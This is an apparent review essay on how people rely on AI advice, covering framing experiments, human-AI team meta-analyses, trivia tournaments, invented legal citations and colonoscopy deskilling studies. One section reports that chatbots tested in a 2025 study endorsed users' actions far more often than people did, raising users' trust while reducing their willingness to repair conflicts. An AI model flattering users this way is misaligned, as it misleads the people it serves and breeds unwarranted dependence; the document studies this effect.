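People can infer little from a job title about what sort of mind an AI has. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change beliefs about the AI's mind directly. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator and much of the same content. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

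In November 2024, 470 American adults watched one of the videos or no video, then rated how fully language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who watched the companion video gave cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, an average rating of 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Yet they trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77).

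The researchers tested reliance in August 2025 with 604 new participants. Some watched a video first. All of them then answered eight hard two-option factual questions and rated language models on ten of the mental capacities, with the two tasks in random order. Everyone saw answers from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, Theta might first say yes and later mention a complete ban on diving in the area.

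People gave the same answer as Theta 74 to 77 percent of the time whichever video they had seen, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But the machine video changed which of Theta's answers they accepted.

| | Agreed with consistent answers | Agreed with self-contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85% | 62% |
| Machine video | 87% | 57% |

Viewers of the machine video were therefore more selective about which answers they doubted, rather than more suspicious of all of them. There was no reason to expect this to raise their scores, because half of the self-contradictory answers were right. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error, but an answer that is only a number, such as "28.0", can't contradict itself.

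The companion video led people to believe that language models have more developed minds, but it didn't lead them to accept more of Theta's answers. This is evidence against the idea that believing an AI has a more developed mind directly causes over-reliance. However, the experiment used only one short video followed by eight low-stakes questions, and someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year may hold the belief much more firmly.

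### Expecting to do better

Earlier experiments had shown that a sentence or two could change how people experience an AI. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes gave people a short statement about a chatbot's motives before they talked to it. In *Friend or foe?*, an ASU News interview with two of the researchers, Pataranutaporn says people who imagined the chatbot had a caring motive tended to find it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model.

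The researchers also found a feedback loop in which people's beliefs affected how they wrote to the chatbot, its replies changed in response, and the replies reinforced the beliefs. Since the replies vary with the belief, the effect of the belief alone is hard to isolate in live conversation. The study also measured people's opinions of the chatbot but not whether they followed its mistakes.

Pataranutaporn compares the effect to a placebo, a sugar pill that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), Kosch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles and told them that an adaptive AI was supporting them, though there was no AI. People expected to do better with its help, and they still believed afterwards that it had helped.

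Kloft and colleagues (2024) then tried to lower such expectations. They told some participants in a letter-recognition task that an AI would improve their performance, and told others that the AI would make their performance worse. Again, there was no AI. Expectations stayed high in both groups.

Sham AI gives no answers, so participants in these studies could not over-rely on them. The experiments isolate the inflated expectation, which may partly explain why law-test participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study overrated their own scores. The second experiment may also help explain why labels and videos often have so little effect. People already have an opinion of AI when they arrive, and a sentence from an experimenter may not change it.

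### Praising the AI's abilities

In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance* (Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik, 2025), 592 participants used an AI system to help them make decisions about electricity tariffs with changing prices. The researchers separately described the system's autonomy and its ability to learn in either positive or negative terms, while keeping the facts the same.

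A positive description of the AI's ability to learn made people trust it more, and that trust fully explained the effect on reliance. A positive description of its autonomy made people rely on it less, and trust only partly explained this. One possible reason is that people like an adviser that improves but don't want one that acts without them. A superintelligence would presumably both learn and act alone to an extreme degree, so telling people about one could raise their reliance in one way and lower it in another.

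Another experiment gave company founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI performs. The results come from a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning, as summarised by Buteau in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*. Compared with pessimistic information, optimistic information raised founders' estimates of AI performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate work to AI alone by about 4 points. Founders with similar opinions of the AI still differed widely in how much they would delegate. These were stated intentions, and founders may act differently in practice.

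None of these experiments told people that the AI was superhuman. The founders' study comes closest, and it suggests that people hand over more work when they have a higher opinion of an AI's performance. It can't show how much more they would hand over if they believed the AI had a superior mind. The information moved the founders' estimates of the AI's performance by only 5 points, while the gap between thinking a chatbot is right half the time and thinking it is nearly always right is more than 40. If delegation kept rising at the same rate, that gap would increase willingness to delegate by more than 30 points, but there are no grounds to assume that it would.

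Believing that an AI is superintelligent could also have a large effect even if labeling it that way has a small one. About half of the American users in Rainie's survey already considered language models smarter than themselves, so telling them this would change little. And some people would distrust a company that called its product a superintelligence.

A direct test would collect people's own answers, tell some of them that the AI outperforms experts in nearly every field, and then show everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice. Comparing the groups would show whether the belief makes people accept more right advice, more wrong advice, or both.

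### Polish, certainty and length

Most users start using a chatbot without reading a description of it, so they form their opinion of it from its answers. Several features of an answer can raise that opinion without making the answer more likely to be right.

Readers trust polished writing because polish used to take effort, and a colleague who made the effort to write a clear, tidy report had probably checked it too. A chatbot writes just as tidily when nobody has checked anything. One respondent in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey of roughly 990 people, complained about colleagues who forward polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". But 76 respondents treated stock AI phrasing and formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text.

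Theta's answers suggest that good writing may persuade some readers even when an answer contradicts itself. All the answers were about 100 words long and in a similar style, and people agreed with 62 percent of the self-contradictory ones. On a question with two options, random guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement. The experiment didn't collect people's answers without Theta, so their prior opinions may account for some of the difference.

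Professional expertise doesn't always protect people from obvious mistakes. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) is a case study of journalists who used AI to turn their work into videos. Even professionals filmed material containing phrases the AI had made up. The researchers suspected that the journalists assumed the AI was the expert, even in their own field, but didn't test this. Haste could have produced the same result.

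Stated certainty affects people because confident human advisers usually have something to lose. A doctor who says "I'm sure" and turns out to be wrong damages her reputation, so her confidence is some evidence that she's right. A chatbot faces no such consequence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues asked language models to say how confident they were, and an average of 47 percent of the confident answers were wrong. Newer models may do better. In the same study, people relied heavily on answers whether or not they expressed certainty, so a plain statement seems to pass for a confident one, as it did with the engineer's chatbot, which never said it was sure about 28.0.

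Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the confident manner comes from training. Developers train models on people's judgements of which reply is better, and the researchers found that the people judging were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty.

A longer explanation can make an answer more convincing because it appears to contain more evidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra words did not improve accuracy. An explanation is useful when it contains a step that the reader can check, such as the sum in the bat-and-ball puzzle. Three paragraphs about how laboratories measure the heat in coke would not help the engineer decide between 28.0 and 24.8.

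### An adviser that agrees

Sycophancy works differently, because the user supplies the answer. If a chatbot agrees with her only because she has shown it what she thinks, its agreement gives her no new evidence. Yet it looks to her like independent confirmation, and the more highly she thinks of the chatbot, the stronger that confirmation seems.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), whose first author, Myra Cheng, also led the oracle study, measured how common such agreement was and how it affected people. The 11 AI models tested endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one where participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair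 the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

In these experiments, the chatbot's own behaviour changed people's trust, whereas the labels and videos were outside attempts to change it. A user may therefore come to see a chatbot as wise partly because it keeps telling her she is right.

The usual measures of reliance can miss this. If the engineer had guessed 28, the chatbot had repeated her number, and she had kept her answer, her weight of advice would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But she might now put the number in the budget without looking it up.

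## Experiments on teams of people and AI

A person with a chatbot usually does better than the same person alone, but the chatbot alone might do even better. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together do better than either alone. For this to happen, the person must be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and must be able to tell which cases those are.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the example of an earlier experiment that used the same design for different tasks. People classified pictures of birds in one task and looked for fake hotel reviews in another. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both.

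| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | If someone always chose correctly between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently and that the final answer is right whenever either of them is. By this calculation, people could have added about 15 points to the AI's score on the hotel reviews, but they lowered it by 4. They were often right where the AI was wrong, but they couldn't tell when. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, while people who score 55 percent on a yes-or-no question have little basis for that judgment.

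### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

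The average team scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (pooled g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams still scored higher than people working alone (g = 0.64).

The average combines two opposite results. Teams did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A user who correctly believes that the chatbot knows better than she does is in the second situation, where the typical team would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave. But she could be wrong, and the experimenters knew who was better only because they had tested both.

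Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and in over 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open the possibility that newer AI would make a better partner.

On average, teams of people and generative AI have so far done worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated an earlier meta-analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams' shortfall against the better member was larger than in the earlier analysis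 (g = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall (g = −0.20). The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

Teams did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, perhaps because each did what it was good at, but those experiments could also have differed from the rest in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 2024 papers, found that teams whose AI explained its advice tended to do better than either member alone if people also learned how their decisions had turned out, and to fall short if they didn't. Explanations may help little if people never find out which ones were wrong.

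### Advice that can answer back

In many older experiments, the AI gave a recommendation and the person couldn't reply. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5 percent right. Some worked with GPT-4o, which got 71 percent right by itself, and others with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got 39 percent.

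GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and Llama raised it by an estimated 16. Even a model that was worse than its users helped them. People also improved on questions that their model couldn't solve alone, which they can't have done just by copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then ran a similar analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. People with the AI did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. The two experiments used different questions and different AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. People who can reply can also ask the same question again, and the same model may give a different answer.

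The people who did best alone weren't always the ones who did best with AI. People benefited more from the model if their messages showed a better grasp of what information it had and lacked, though these people were no better at solving problems alone. Someone who assumes that the chatbot knows everything has no reason to think about what it might be missing and so might work poorly with it, but the study didn't measure that belief.

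### Quiz players with two AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with more skill and more reason to care. They ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players, several of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams, each of which drafted two AI teammates from a pool of 16. Entrants in an open competition had built these AIs on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first the players knew the AIs only by nicknames such as Magicarp.

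On some questions any player, human or AI, could buzz in, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an AI they had stopped trusting. One AI assigned 90 percent confidence to the answer "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams.

On the other questions, the humans agreed on an answer, then saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

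| | Right |
|---|---|
| Humans' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The AIs, if the team always knew which one to copy | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is complementarity by a strict standard, since the teams beat even a perfect choice between their two AIs. But the question writers had sought this result by exploiting known weaknesses of people and of AI.

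The players seldom relied on the AIs wrongly. When their first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, they failed to take it 3.9 percent of the time, or in 39 of 998 cases. When their first answer was right, they dropped it for an AI's wrong one 1.7 percent of the time, or in 11 of 666 cases. (These cases add up to 1,664, although the paper reports only 1,440 decisions, so the rates are approximate.)

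The 1.7 percent figure makes the players look a little better at keeping right answers than they were. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with their right answer, which made it easy to keep. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed, the players gave up the right answer 8 times, or 12.9 percent.

The paper contradicts itself about what happens when both AIs agree on a wrong answer, the case that matters most for a team that thinks highly of AI. According to the text, over-reliance then rises above 10 percent, but the detailed breakdown shows that no team gave up a right answer when the AIs agreed. All 11 cases of a team giving up a right answer happened when the AIs disagreed, so the 12.9 percent must come from cases in which the AIs gave two different wrong answers. The breakdown doesn't show how often the AIs shared a wrong answer while the humans had the right one, and this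 may have happened too rarely to test any team. Gor and colleagues also report that teams were right every time they switched to an answer that both AIs shared, but this leaves out the cases where the humans and both AIs were all wrong.

An AI did more harm when it agreed with the players' wrong answer. When one AI backed that answer and the other gave the right one, the wrong answer had a two-to-one majority, counting the players' own guess, and the players kept it in 20 of 31 cases (64.5 percent). These 31 cases accounted for about half of all the under-reliance in the tournaments.

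Players got better with practice at choosing between the two AIs. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent by the end. They mostly relied on their own knowledge of the subject, which led them to the right answer about nine times in ten. They went by the AIs' stated confidence in only 11 cases, and chose correctly in 6 of them.

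### Showing people the AI's two best answers

Complementarity is harder to find on questions that weren't designed to produce it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) took 1,886 questions from existing tests of knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and spotting deception, and compared GPT-5-mini with 420 online workers who weren't experts in the subjects. On the questions used for the final comparison, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time.

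The workers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so a method that always picked the correct answer when either side had it would have scored about 78 percent. The researchers tested a method that chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was. It scored 69.3 percent, a gain over the AI alone that could easily be chance. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

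Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI split the question into parts, proposed an answer to each, and asked the person for help with the parts it was unsure about. It then combined the answers to the parts into a final answer.

| | AI's own answer right (46 questions) | AI's own answer wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
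|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the researchers | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised scores by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and participants still adopted its suggestion 61 percent of the time. They tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. They scored 38.3 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for copying the AI's own answer every time.

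The paper reports that splitting questions also made people more accurate, but its tables show a score slightly below that of people without help. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the deception questions, in which participants had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none of its sub-questions covered the suspicious behaviour. All the resulting answers were wrong. Without those questions, splitting raised the score from about 25 to 31 percent. People in the no-help group could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the experiment may understate the benefit of either kind of help.

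### Better AI, less effort

People may also do badly with a good AI because they stop trying. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, because he could check their judgments against the applicants' scores on an international test. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which kind they had.

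Recruiters with better AI judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with worse AI. Those with better AI spent less time on each application and more often followed the AI's recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the worse AI's advice, but any changes they made to the perfect AI's advice could only make it less accurate.

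Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a simple model. Like the engineer deciding whether to check an answer, a recruiter studies an application only if she expects to lose more by following the AI than by making the effort. Say a right decision is worth 1 to her, and studying the application guarantees one but takes effort that she counts as a loss of 0.1. If the AI leaves her 85 percent sure, she studies the application and gets it right. If a better AI leaves her 95 percent sure, she follows it and is wrong one time in twenty. Her choice is sensible, because the extra accuracy from studying the application is worth only 0.05 to her. Her employer, who wants good hires and doesn't feel her effort, is worse off with the better AI.

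The loss shrinks as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. It also depends on her being more accurate than the AI when she tries. If careful study made her right only 90 percent of the time, the employer would gain when she followed an AI that was right 95 percent of the time. This is the more likely situation for many people who now work with a chatbot on a subject in which it is stronger than they are.

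The recruiters' AI was a scoring algorithm, and the evidence from chatbots is less direct. Ethan Mollick, writing in Big Think, describes a business problem that the Boston Consulting Group chose because the AI would get it wrong. Consultants solved it 84 percent of the time without AI, and 60 to 70 percent of the time with it. Mollick thinks that the consultants, like the recruiters, paid too little attention when they used AI, but the experiment didn't compare a better chatbot with a worse one. Riedl and Weidmann did make that comparison, and found that the better model helped people at least as much as the worse one.

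Interviews suggest that chatbot users make a trade-off much like the one in Dell'Acqua's model. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they checked less when the stakes were low, they were short of time or they were confident in the AI. One began checking properly again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

People who take part in an AI agent's work can still miss its mistakes. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people work with AI agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Taking part in the planning and the individual steps let users fix some errors, but it didn't make their trust match the results. The researchers think that plausible plans misled users into trusting agents that were wrong.

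### Five people who copy one source

When several people consult the same chatbot, they can lose something that no individual would miss. Suppose five engineers vote on whether a batch of coke meets the specification. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

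If all five people copy a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time, each becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls from 84 to 80 percent because their five votes are always the same.

The comparison reverses if the chatbot is right more than 84 percent of the time, or if the engineers' own mistakes are correlated. For example, they might all have trained at the same firm and, on half of the questions, share a single opinion that is right 70 percent of the time. Their vote would then be right only about 77 percent of the time, and they would do better to copy the chatbot.

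The next table shows how often the majority is right when only some of them copy the chatbot and the others judge independently.

| Engineers who copy | Chatbot right 80% | Chatbot right 90% | Chatbot right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| One | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Two | 85% | 91% | 94% |
| Three or more | 80% | 90% | 95% |

One or two votes copied from the chatbot raise the group's accuracy in every column, because they add a more accurate voter whose mistakes differ from everyone else's. A third copied vote gives the chatbot a majority, so the remaining engineers can no longer change the result. This third vote lowers the group's accuracy if the chatbot is right 80 or 90 percent of the time. It raises accuracy if the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, because the other engineers' votes were mostly making the group less accurate.

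The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems, based on more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Adding a single AI to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of AIs. The advantage depends on people reaching their own diagnoses, because a doctor who copies the AI also repeats its mistakes.

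### What a group leaves unsaid

Real groups often discuss decisions badly before making them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 three-person groups a "hidden profile", a problem that a group can solve only by pooling what its members know. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. All three members saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, and the best one stood out only when the group combined all the ratings.

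Groups tend to fail at this because they discuss what everyone already knows. Quiet members keep their information to themselves, and an early favourite can win before anyone has considered the alternatives. Without help, all three members chose the best candidate in only 32.6 percent of groups.

Other groups had a language model that could read the chat but not the ratings. It summarised the discussion, prompted members who had said little, and argued for another candidate when members agreed too quickly. These groups succeeded 56.5 percent of the time, whether the model wrote to everyone or to each member privately. When it wrote to everyone, members shared more of their private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 ratings compared with 1.7 without help. Some of the improvement may just reflect more agreement, since a group counted as successful only if all three members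 chose the same candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous.

The model in that experiment had no answer for the group to defer to. A chatbot that the group regards as all-knowing might have the opposite effect, although this is conjecture. Everyone sees its answer early, so that answer could easily become the initial favourite. The engineer's colleague may know that the coke arrives wet, but if he assumes the chatbot has already allowed for this, he has no reason to bring it up, and nobody else will know that anything is missing. Córdova and colleagues mention over-reliance and disengagement as risks of putting AI into groups, but they didn't test the effect of presenting it as an authority.

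Managers whose companies already listed AI agents on the organisation chart assigned themselves less responsibility when the AI was an "employee", but they were reviewing documents alone. In a group discussion, each member could also leave the checking to the others or to a chatbot they trusted. Slow changes of this kind are hard to study in a single session. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents or robots and found that few had looked at how such teams form or how they develop over a long time.

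The quiz players muted AIs that did badly and deferred mostly when they had no answer or weren't confident in their own, so they didn't behave as if the AIs were superior minds. When they were stuck or unsure in this way, they took an AI's answer 96 percent of the time, and that answer was right about three-quarters of the time. But the rules made them agree on their own answer before they saw the AIs' answers, so no AI could discourage anyone from speaking up first. No team saw the AIs' answers at the start, so the tournaments can't show how much that rule protected the discussion.

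## Cases from courts, clinics and workplaces

The quiz players soon learned whether an AI had misled them, because the organisers had the answers. In ordinary work there is no answer key, so people find mistakes only if they have a reason to look. Lawyers in court cases have one, because they want to find weaknesses in the other side's arguments.

### Invented precedents

Lawyers cite earlier decisions in their briefs to show that the law supports their client. A chatbot asked for such decisions may supply cases that never happened, with names, dates and quotations. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings that deal with these fabrications. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), an AI vendor's blog.

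The list had 206 cases when NPR (2025) spoke to Charlotin in July 2025 and had grown to 1,545 by 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). It gained about four cases a day over those eleven months and has gained about five a day since.

These figures can't show how often lawyers who use AI file invented citations. As Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. The count depends on three quantities that nobody has measured. Let N be the number of filings that people prepare with AI, p the share of them that contain an invention, and k the share of those inventions that a court notices and writes about. Then:

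cases in the database = N × p × k

The database can grow faster even as AI-assisted briefs become less likely to contain invented material. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, 2 percent contain an invention, and courts write about a tenth of those. The database gains 200 cases. If lawyers file 400,000 the next year and only 1 percent contain an invention, it gains 400. A rise could also mean only that judges have started looking harder. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found, so the share that reaches the database may be small.

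### The lawyer who went on filing

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer defending the company Affable Avenue in a trademark suit in New York, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Judge Failla writes in *Opinion and Order* that the brief was "peppered with false citations", and she was also concerned about how long he took to correct them. Her ruling of 5 February 2026 describes three occasions when he filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*.

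A lawyer kept filing unchecked AI text despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. When the judge let him explain himself in person, he gave "many answers, only a few of which were true", according to a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). She entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on whether it had infringed anything. The client might now have to sue him for malpractice. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use.

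The judge objected to Feldman's failure to verify what he filed, not to lawyers using AI for research and writing, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). His failure to check shows over-reliance, but it doesn't show that he thought the chatbot knew the law better than he did. By his second and third offences, he should have known that it made cases up. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got this kind of feedback stopped trusting a bad chatbot fairly quickly. Haste or habit explains his later filings at least as well as a high opinion of the chatbot does.

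Looking up a citation, the check he skipped, might take a lawyer five minutes, or $25 at $300 an hour. In another New York case, LeTennier, a court fined a lawyer $5,000 for invented material, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. If a lookup always exposes a fake and a fine of that size is the only thing at stake, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one citation in 200 is invented. If the lawyer could also lose the case, checking is worthwhile even when fakes are much rarer.

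Most of the known penalties are far milder than Feldman's. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course about AI and still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. A brief can therefore cite invented cases and still reach the right conclusion, much as the engineer's budget could be acceptable with a bad heating value in it. But Linda Kevins, a judge in New York, pointed out that opponents and courts waste time and money on the fakes, and that real judges may suffer when their names appear on bogus opinions.

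The New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt for filing a brief with made-up witnesses and testimony, according to News From The States. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the brief was part of an appeal against a murder conviction and that ChatGPT had invented police testimony. A lawyer can check testimony against the trial record, which shows who appeared and what they said. Lange and Grundmann both treat this kind of evidence as a reason not to defer, because the user has it and the system may not.

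### Endoscopists on days without the AI

When a doctor overlooks a growth during a colonoscopy, no opponent points it out and the omission may never come to light, so researchers have to compare detection rates across many patients. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison from four centres in Poland. The AI was an image detector that marked suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. It didn't converse or give reasons, and people are unlikely to take it for a superior mind. The study is relevant here because it examines what happens to people's own checking after they have worked with a machine that does some of it.

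The centres introduced the detector at the end of 2021. It then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while the doctors got used to the detector. They counted how often an examination found cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

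| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

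In the last row of the table, detection with the AI is about three points higher than on AI-off days in the same months, which suggests that the AI helps. But it is also about three points lower than in the months before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefits of such detectors, because the doctors in the comparison group had already got worse. However, detection could also have fallen on both kinds of day because something else had changed, such as the patients. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance.

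Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting each colon. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the drop in detection, but the patients may have differed in ways that weren't recorded. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had raised their rates in the first three months.

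The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. But the study was too small to rule out a large change.

Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters in the same journal. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues object to treating the result as simple decline. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may attend more to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the colon. They distinguish this gradual change from automation bias, the problem in the trial of physicians in Pakistan. In their view, reallocating skill becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to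 preserve the skills its staff need when the tool is off or wrong.

### What happened when the detector went away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without an AI polyp detector, then with one, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This is easier to record than the share that found an adenoma, because identifying an adenoma requires a laboratory test.

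| | Before | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the detector was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland, 0.69, falls below that interval, so the Norwegian data make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, although the two studies measured different things. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret, because they were still gaining experience between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

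The two results could both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without the AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors could still find polyps but had relaxed, and would presumably recover if they had to do all the looking themselves.

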